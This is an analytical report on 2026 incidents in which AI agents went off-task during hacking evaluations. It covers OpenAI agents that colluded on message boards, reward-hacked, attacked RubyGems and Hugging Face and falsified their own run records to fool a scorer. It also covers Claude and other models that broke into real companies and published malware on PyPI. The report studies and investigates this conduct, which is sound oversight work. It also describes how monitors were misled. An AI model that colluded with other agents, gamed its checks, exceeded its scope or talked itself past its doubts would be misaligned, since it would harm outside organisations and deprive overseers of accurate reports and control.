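In September, outsiders found incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) describes how agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public software library, on May 11. RubyGems had to suspend new sign-ups for several days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit that studies AI safety, traced the packages to OpenAI. The company then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information. This may be an accurate description of the tasks, but it omits the agents' methods, which the Nightingale Collective reported included trying to steal users' access keys.

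The group understood from people around RubyGems that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its own records, or may have known and kept quiet. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, supports the first explanation. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role only from the Nightingale Collective. If so, OpenAI's timeline from August may still have gaps, even where the company was trying to be complete.

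OpenAI had disclosed that on May 13 an agent used an exposed token to look for the protein file. According to the same Reuters report, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts that month and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from May 13 onwards. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to find a way in, though they saw no sign that it had worked. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

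Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behaviour in May. That may be so, but another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the tests continued after OpenAI's staff caught agents misbehaving in late May and again on June 27.

### The immediate response

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The company blocked ExploitGym from running. It also sharply reduced internet access from its research sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from them.

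Dealing with the model took longer. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the internal model's family and had secured the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of any models derived from it. On July 29 it found one more version from the same family, which was getting little use, and shut it down. OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage and encrypted them.

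JFrog has since fixed the flaws in Artifactory. According to The Hacker News's summary of JFrog's release notes, attackers could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the server's owner allowed people to use it without logging in. JFrog leaves that setting off by default and advises against it for live systems. OpenAI's timeline shows agents using the rebuilt server without a login, so the setting was probably on. The flaws were new, but OpenAI's configuration seems to have made them easier to exploit.

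Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on July 28 that the company had paused training. OpenAI later specified that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks, and it moved staff to security and safety work. By August 26, some research had restarted under new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

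## Why OpenAI's agents cheated and joined forces

OpenAI never told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and it warned them that they would fail if they got the flag by any route other than the specified flaw. To find out why the agents didn't follow these instructions, OpenAI reviewed the test runs and the agents' earlier training. In its August 26 post, OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

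METR and Redwood Research looked at the agents' behaviour separately. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. This was too much to read in the time, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught a number of the AI analysts' mistakes and expects it missed others. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calls the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The totals for agents and messages come largely from searches of the records, so they are more reliable than the findings about motive, which depend on how the AI analysts read the transcripts.

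### Tasks with no solution

An ExploitGym task is impossible if nobody could break into the target through the flaw the task specifies. Such tasks got into the set by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether an attacker can use a flaw until someone has built a working attack. According to METR, Wang and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible.

OpenAI instead counted the 198 tasks (22% of the set) that its models had never solved despite many attempts. Some of these may be very hard rather than impossible. The count may also leave out impossible tasks where a model once got the flag through some other flaw.

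Those 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. No other evidence in either investigation links the agents' behaviour so closely to a single cause.

The agent that started the main board had one of these tasks. The flaw in its task affected only data that the target program discarded unused, so it could never have led to the flag. The agent concluded this after hours of work. By then it had noticed other agents using the same package server, and it left a message there asking for ideas. According to METR, agents commonly reached the board after getting stuck on an impossible task and looking for other versions of the target software, or for instructions online. This search led them to the package server, where they came across the other agents.

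Agents given impossible tasks do not always behave this way. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 102 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, but stopping early left it little time to misbehave. Less often, agents that judged a flaw unusable looked for new flaws to attack.

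### Agents that rarely gave up

OpenAI's agents mostly kept working. The company wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can get. Agents were more likely to take part in the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. OpenAI also found that some agents turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

This pattern may arise because long effort changes what an agent is willing to try, or because an agent that runs for days has more chances to come across the board. OpenAI's comparison does not separate these explanations. In either case, the test settings that best reveal a model's full ability also give it the most opportunity to go wrong.

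### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI used specially improved monitors to search its internal model's training records for the kinds of behaviour seen in July. It found that the model had learned persistence and teamwork, along with things nobody meant to teach it.

During part of one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could only send inputs to the hidden original and compare the results. It found a way to access the stored original, copied it and submitted the copy. Its reasoning briefly covered whether this was allowed, then concluded: "We just need solve. Fine." The copy earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future.

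In another case, the task was to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. OpenAI says the model also received rewards in cases like this, where the intended method didn't work and it found another. The company tries to repair faulty training tasks, but its training runs are so large that some always get through.

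Unauthorised communication between agents also developed during training. OpenAI trains its frontier models to hand parts of a task to helper agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found their own way to communicate. Typically, one agent left a note on a shared system, often as a memory aid, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the habit carried over from training with the official tool, where cooperation helps agents succeed.

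The internal model had also been in training while the first message board existed. Agents had a new board within about two days of losing the old one. The model had probably learned to look for such boards, though this has not been proven.

OpenAI is the only source for all of this, because METR's investigation did not cover the training. A behaviour that becomes more common during training does not necessarily cause what happens later, and OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed". A controlled experiment, like the one in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks, would be better evidence. The internal model's training can't be the whole explanation, because 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that METR received from agents on the main board came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model already on the market.

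### How the message board grew

Three hours after the first message, late on July 8, the main board had 1,188 messages from 53 agents. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These agents had many different tasks but were stuck at the same point. According to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, they needed only four hours to develop a "universal cheat", a way to work out the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without attacking the target. They believed that the scorer would reject flags obtained this way. From then on, much of the work on the board went into finding a way to fool the scorer, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

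About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its own projects. The new agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

The agents also developed rules that let them ask each other to hold off from an action, or veto it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. Another complained that a peer was blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause.

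More surprisingly, agents risked their own tasks to help the others. Some experiments on the scorer could wreck the run of the agent that tried them, so recruiters on the board looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. It gave in after another agent told it to honour its commitment, arguing that the volunteer's score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. Several volunteers' runs ended early.

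Part of this cooperation was closer to calculation than loyalty, even though the agents talked of "sacrifice". Volunteers often reasoned that they had no chance left of a good score, so they had little to lose by helping. But agents also shared discoveries and built tools for others when they had nothing to gain. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration could explain why agents accepted assignments from each other, though METR did not have the scope to check this.

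Once the attack on Hugging Face began to work, nearly all the agents on the board joined in. About 20% of the active agents were taking part when one of them showed that it could read files on the company's servers. The share soon passed 90%. Most did not need to be told to join. METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and only 25 had cited an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons.

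### Doubts and refusals

The agents did not mistake the attack for part of the test. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often wrote that their own or others' actions were outside their task. One recognised that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A message from another agent could end such doubts. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its task did not cover real companies. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

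Some agents stayed out. METR describes one that identified the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes others that left after seeing what was on the board. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. More often, agents that objected changed their behavior only slightly. For example, one agent with a key to Hugging Face's cloud systems avoided restarting or deleting machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

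The clearest case of an objector succeeding involved an email. One agent had found a way to send messages from a hijacked application, and it proposed on the board that it ask the owner of a private dataset for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan. The agents were breaking into a company's servers at the time, so their limits were real but inconsistent, and what other agents said could reinforce or remove them.

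None of the agents that objected told a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the authority.

### Answers or the scorer

The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes that agents inferred the site might hold solutions to their tasks and tried to get them. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is a personal account by one of the METR investigators, who started with the same assumption but found that most of the attackers already had a way to get the flags and were looking for information about the scorer.

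Some agents read the ExploitGym paper after they reached the internet, and the agents' idea of how the scorer worked came from it. They assumed that OpenAI would apply the paper's second check, in which another AI agent searches the transcript for the intended flaw. This was a reasonable assumption, because they had been told that any other approach would count as a failure, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag.

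An agent could therefore have submitted the flag it had worked out and received full marks. Some instead kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the right flag, though the break-in did not raise their scores. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to notice this in their transcripts. Some tried to fool the scorer by falsifying the records of their own runs, and METR found successful small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts.

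If the agents had known that the flag was enough, many would probably have submitted it and stopped. OpenAI would then have gotten inflated scores and might have overestimated its models' hacking skills, but the attack on Hugging Face might never have happened.

METR's evidence on motive comes from the same 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI analysts found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. It also warns that the two motives are hard to tell apart, and a record of an earlier attempt could be useful for both.

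Many agents had no clear plan. The first to run a command on a Hugging Face machine hoped that other agents' logs would contain new ideas, and noted that it had plenty of budget left to help the others. The agent that had handed out so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the ExploitGym targets. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest.

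METR's account explains the attack better, because it shows why agents carried on after they had their flags. OpenAI's account fits some earlier steps. For instance, the agent that broke into the application on Modal on July 9 was searching for ExploitGym solutions and hoped that an earlier agent had left one there. But OpenAI's post, published on the same day as its technical report, also describes how preoccupied the agents were with the scorer. Hiding the answers better helps test designers if agents are after answers, but these agents had found a way to produce them within hours.

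### Outlier or warning shot

On August 26 OpenAI described the incident in the technical report as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. In the post, published the same day, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

There is some reason to call the incident an "outlier". OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the main board were a small minority, probably no more than 6%. Most of them ran on a research prototype that the company never meant to release. In later tests, OpenAI found that its normal product settings made attacks on infrastructure far rarer. The scale was also new. Cotra points out that six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved a single agent that changed a test so that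 it would pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see.

The causes, however, were ordinary. OpenAI deliberately makes its models persistent, and its training accidentally includes impossible tasks. Probing and data sharing were already increasing in training before the July test began. Agents also created message boards repeatedly, one in May and two within about six hours on July 8. The agent that created the second July 8 board did not know about the first. METR found traces of several other channels, some on the open internet.

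Agents at other companies had behaved similarly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 that drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks. The attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, but its causes were common enough that "warning shot" describes it better than "outlier".

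It is harder to judge how serious a warning the incident is. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The first claim is only an impression. METR's findings also give some reason for doubt, since the agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people and concentrated on an automated scorer. Cotra answers that they could easily have aimed the same effort at human investigators, and that a later group might leave fewer traces. That is plausible, but nothing in the July transcripts shows agents trying to hide from people on that scale.

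In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The evidence on what caused this incident supports their warning. A stronger sandbox would have made the break-in harder, but the agents would still have had impossible tasks and a tendency to keep trying. OpenAI is now changing its training to address both problems by rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

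## A test range left connected to the internet by mistake

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were working in a test range from Irregular that had a live internet connection neither company knew about, so they had not needed to defeat a sandbox. Axios corrected its story about the cases because the models had not "escaped" from anything.

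Anthropic has since found a fourth case. OpenAI, Meta and Google have each confirmed that their models also attacked real systems during Irregular's tests.

### How the range came to be open

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, an AI testing company with very large customers, in 2023. It has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In August, Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a report on what had gone wrong. According to the report, a round of testing before a release typically involves at least thousands of simulated attacks, and Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete it.

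The accidents happened in one of its most advanced sets of tests, which measures whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. In one scenario, the model helps a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. It has to explore the company's network, find keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The seven Claude runs that went wrong each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

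Irregular built the networks and the fictional companies in them. In its prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, which was false. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but neither company has explained in detail who misunderstood what. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Lahav admits to "one failure on our end", a single configuration error in an environment that Irregular uses in many settings. Nevo says that Anthropic's instructions, which Irregular could not see, also misled the model in one case. If so, Irregular ran the network without knowing what Anthropic had told Claude about it, and Anthropic relied on a description of the network that it had not checked.

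The error was easier to find in some tests than in others. In one, Claude's own machine was online, so trying to load a web page from it would have revealed the problem at once. In others, the internet was reachable through the target machines or through credentials Claude found during the task. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped.

### The four Claude incidents

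The earliest case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer reach the target and tried to end the run, but an error in Anthropic's testing software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times.

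Unable to stop, the model looked for other ways forward and found a route to the internet. There it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, with a password stored in a file. The model used the password to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed the system's settings to make it easier to access. It also read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget. Anthropic is less worried about this case than the others, largely because the model kept trying to quit. A working stop command might have prevented the break-in.

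Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, in four runs of the same test. Its task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of one user. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with an almost identical name, whose web application was open to the public.

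In all four runs, the model attacked that business. Across the runs, it took credentials for the business's application and infrastructure and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, which was also the one Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the site's servers no longer responded. Anthropic reported the stolen credentials and the database access in July but did not mention the deletion until September.

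The third case involved an internal research model roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. It was working on its task as intended when the test environment shut down the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines while looking for it. It assumed the systems near its old target belonged to other contestants in the exercise.

One of the neighbouring systems was a real company's application. The model broke in with basic techniques, downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the system remotely. It stopped more than 400 actions after it began attacking neighbouring systems, when it recognised the name of a real company and decided that the company was outside the exercise. Anthropic wrote in September that the model had got into several neighbouring systems, but corrected this a day later to say that it had tried several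 and entered one. The scan itself probably did little harm, but it shows how many outsiders a single run could reach.

Mythos 5 got malicious software onto the most systems. In the fictional company's files, it found instructions for new developers to install a software package that did not exist. The package was supposed to come from PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under the missing name so that the fictional company would install it. Anthropic thinks this could have been the intended solution, but the model had access to the real PyPI.

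The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To buy the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI accepted, opened an account and published three versions of the package.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into that company's live database. The model was preparing another package when the run timed out.

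The harm could easily have been worse, because anyone could have downloaded the package and nothing in the test environment would have stopped ordinary developers from doing so. The damage was limited because malware scanners reached the package first and PyPI responded quickly.

Anthropic at first described the three incidents it had found by July as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later put more of the blame on the models' reasoning. Whatever the cause, the outside organisations had not agreed to take part in a test, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins.

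### OpenAI's model and the same website

Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on August 4. An OpenAI model had been looking for a fictional target whose name matched a real website's address, and it attacked the real site. The model got in through what seems to have been a basic security flaw, then found and used credentials for running the site. Irregular had by then found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

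OpenAI's models had also been told, falsely, that they were offline. Anthropic's instructions therefore cannot be the main reason for the accidents, even if they made one accident worse.

The website was probably the one that Opus 4.7 attacked. Irregular says in its report that the Opus 4.7 case involved several customers, whose models went after the same real address. While inside the business's systems, Opus 4.7 also found user accounts whose names suggested a hacking exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. So one mistake over a name appears to have exposed the business to repeated attacks by different companies' models.

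Meta learned of its case from Irregular and confirmed it in early August. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Globes reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used exposed logins in the other two. Google says the attacks caused no damage.

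### What the first search missed

Anthropic's first search covered the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, when it found runs with possible internet access. A day later it had identified the six runs that made up the three incidents it announced on July 30.

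The search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and discovered the January break-in among them.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. It included all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, along with training tasks, the logs of helper agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned the set for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed more closely.

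This method was better suited to finding mistakes in the set-up because it looked for traces of internet use even in tests that were supposed to be offline. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked another break-in on this scale, though it may have missed milder cases.

One reason for caution about the result is that the reviewer was itself a Claude model. Anthropic found that a separate monitor built on Claude would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. The wider search did catch that incident, but Anthropic already knew about all four cases when it ran the search, so finding them again is limited evidence of how well the method would detect an unfamiliar kind of accident.

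### Irregular's explanation

Irregular blames the clash of names on "human oversight". It normally checks that a fictional company does not share its name with a real one, but this website was obscure and the check missed it. The instructions also gave the target's address inside the test network, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed there.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found a similar rate, six runs in 141,006. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring tools are of little use in these tests because a model doing what the testers want also looks like an attacker.

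This is a reasonable explanation for missing the break-ins, but not for missing the internet connection, because seeing that a supposedly sealed network was exchanging data with the outside world didn't require telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Experts quoted by Globes thought monitoring could have revealed the connection in time to stop the tests. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec says Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before it offered to test models.

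Irregular's report also plays down the number of separate failures. It traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and argues that the companies' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says each of its incidents came from a different fictional scenario, and the report barely mentions the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Lahav later described one configuration error that affected many settings, which fits the evidence better. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

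Woodward also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash of names: human error, the obscurity of the website, and the possibility that someone registers a matching address after a test has been designed. One of Irregular's main remedies, checking names again before every run, would mainly help with the last.

Irregular also did not say how many incidents there had been. On August 7, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company would not say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Constantin reports that Irregular had already told the affected developers by then. Irregular's report, published later in August, says that the company had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had yet to confirm its case.

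In November, Lahav gave a further explanation in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, blaming human error and time pressure. The isolation controls had not been set up as intended, and Irregular had fixed the problem within a day. Time pressure may explain the original mistake, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the mistake lasted from January to July, through repeated tests for several customers, when the repair was so simple.

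Irregular disabled the affected test and says that people now review far more of what the models do. It has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and plans to agree each test's set-up with customers in writing. It has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but has given no publication date. Bloomberg reported in November that Lahav had still disclosed few technical details.

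Semafor reports that Irregular has, for now, cut off all internet access for the models it tests. The company does not want every future test to be offline because, like UK AISI, it wants some tests to match the conditions of a real attack. That is a fair argument for deliberately connecting some tests, with suitable controls, but it does not apply to these tests, in which the developers thought the models were offline and had told the models so.

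## Why the Claude models carried on

When Anthropic announced its first three incidents on July 30, it largely excused the models. It wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, and a capture-the-flag task is an instruction to break into something. Test ranges often include realistic details, so a convincing company website did not prove that the company existed. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

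Anthropic also saw a hopeful pattern across the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, had carried on after recognising a real company. Mythos 5 had suspected the truth and then argued itself out of it, and the newest, the internal research model, had stopped by itself. Anthropic warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison but thought they were consistent with newer models behaving better.

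### The revised explanation

By August 31 Anthropic suspected that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. In its full report of September 9, Anthropic blamed two faults in the models, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

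The July explanation had relied on the chain of thought, where the models kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents, and it admitted in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude said.

The company still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done. It regards the two faults as worse forms of behaviour it had already described in system cards. In an earlier business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after calling it unethical.

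### Four ways to examine a run

Anthropic mainly read each model's actions alongside its chain of thought. Because the chain of thought can be incomplete, the company also stopped transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the answer. The answers depended heavily on the question's wording. For example, a general question about what was going on often produced a different reply from a direct question about whether the internet was real.

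In the resampling experiments, researchers counted how often the model still took the harmful action after they had edited the evidence. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the computer's responses. These replays began partway through a run, so the model already had a record of its own bad behaviour, which may be partly why it continued.

The fourth method used two tools to inspect the model's internal activity. A natural language autoencoder turns the activity at one point in the text into a paragraph of plain English, but the paragraph can contain made-up details. The template lens measures how closely this activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word, so it yields only single words.

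Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But both depend on the model giving an honest account of itself, and relying on that misled the company in July. The resampling results probably deserve more weight than Anthropic gives them, since they show what a model does when one piece of evidence changes.

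All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents by early December, though it published two other reports on Anthropic in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August report. The other, from November, was about how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, and is separate from the hacking investigation according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

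### Mythos 5 stopped only when it was certain

Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, worried Anthropic most. Early in the run, it wrote that the package library's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet" and, one action later, that uploading malware to the real library would be an attack and not okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic, its stated reasons were that it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' security certificates and that the computers' clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

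To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of computer output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly and nobody had asked Mythos 5 during the run. Even so, the gap is too large to fit the July explanation that the model couldn't tell.

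Mythos 5's answers to the follow-up questions suggest that its judgement got worse as it went on. Soon after it chose to upload the package, it acknowledged possible effects on the real world in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when it published the package, more than 1,000 actions later, it was close to zero, even though the model had gathered more evidence that it was on the real internet. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

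When Mythos 5 conceded that its actions might cause harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it retracted this and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when challenged.

The resampling results are more damaging because the model's doubts had almost no effect on its actions. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the package, Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. In one replay, it wrote that the library looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding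 regardless".

Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the researchers inserted a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never used that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to put the package. Mythos 5 did avoid targets it knew to be real, but it stopped only when it was certain, and anyone about to publish malware should stop when there is a serious chance that the library is real.

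Reminders of the rules wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of replays. When the model had done one turn of work since the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns it stopped in 40%. Without the reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Momentum may also help explain the biased reasoning, since a model that has spent hours treating the internet as fake has a long record of its own statements to that effect.

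The evidence from inside the model is much weaker. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them, the autoencoder produced a description suggesting that the environment was real, although the model's text expressed no such doubt. The template lens found slightly more signs of uncertainty in these passages than in comparable ones. Anthropic considers both results inconclusive. It also examined 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless, and in 103 of them the autoencoder indicated that the model was building a justification. The model was writing an argument in these answers, and the autoencoder may have detected only that. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone.

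### The research model looked harder and still got it wrong

The internal research model put more effort into the question. After the test environment shut down the model's target, the model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Some evidence supported this, such as the absence of a well-known public storage site and some implausibly fast replies. But fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while the original had read only 31% that way during the run. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

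In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that this model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Further tests showed that the name mattered, but that the stop was also partly luck. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it recognised the name and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, and Anthropic does not know how likely that was. The model never stopped when the company name was made up, and always stopped when researchers added a statement to its reasoning that the company was real.

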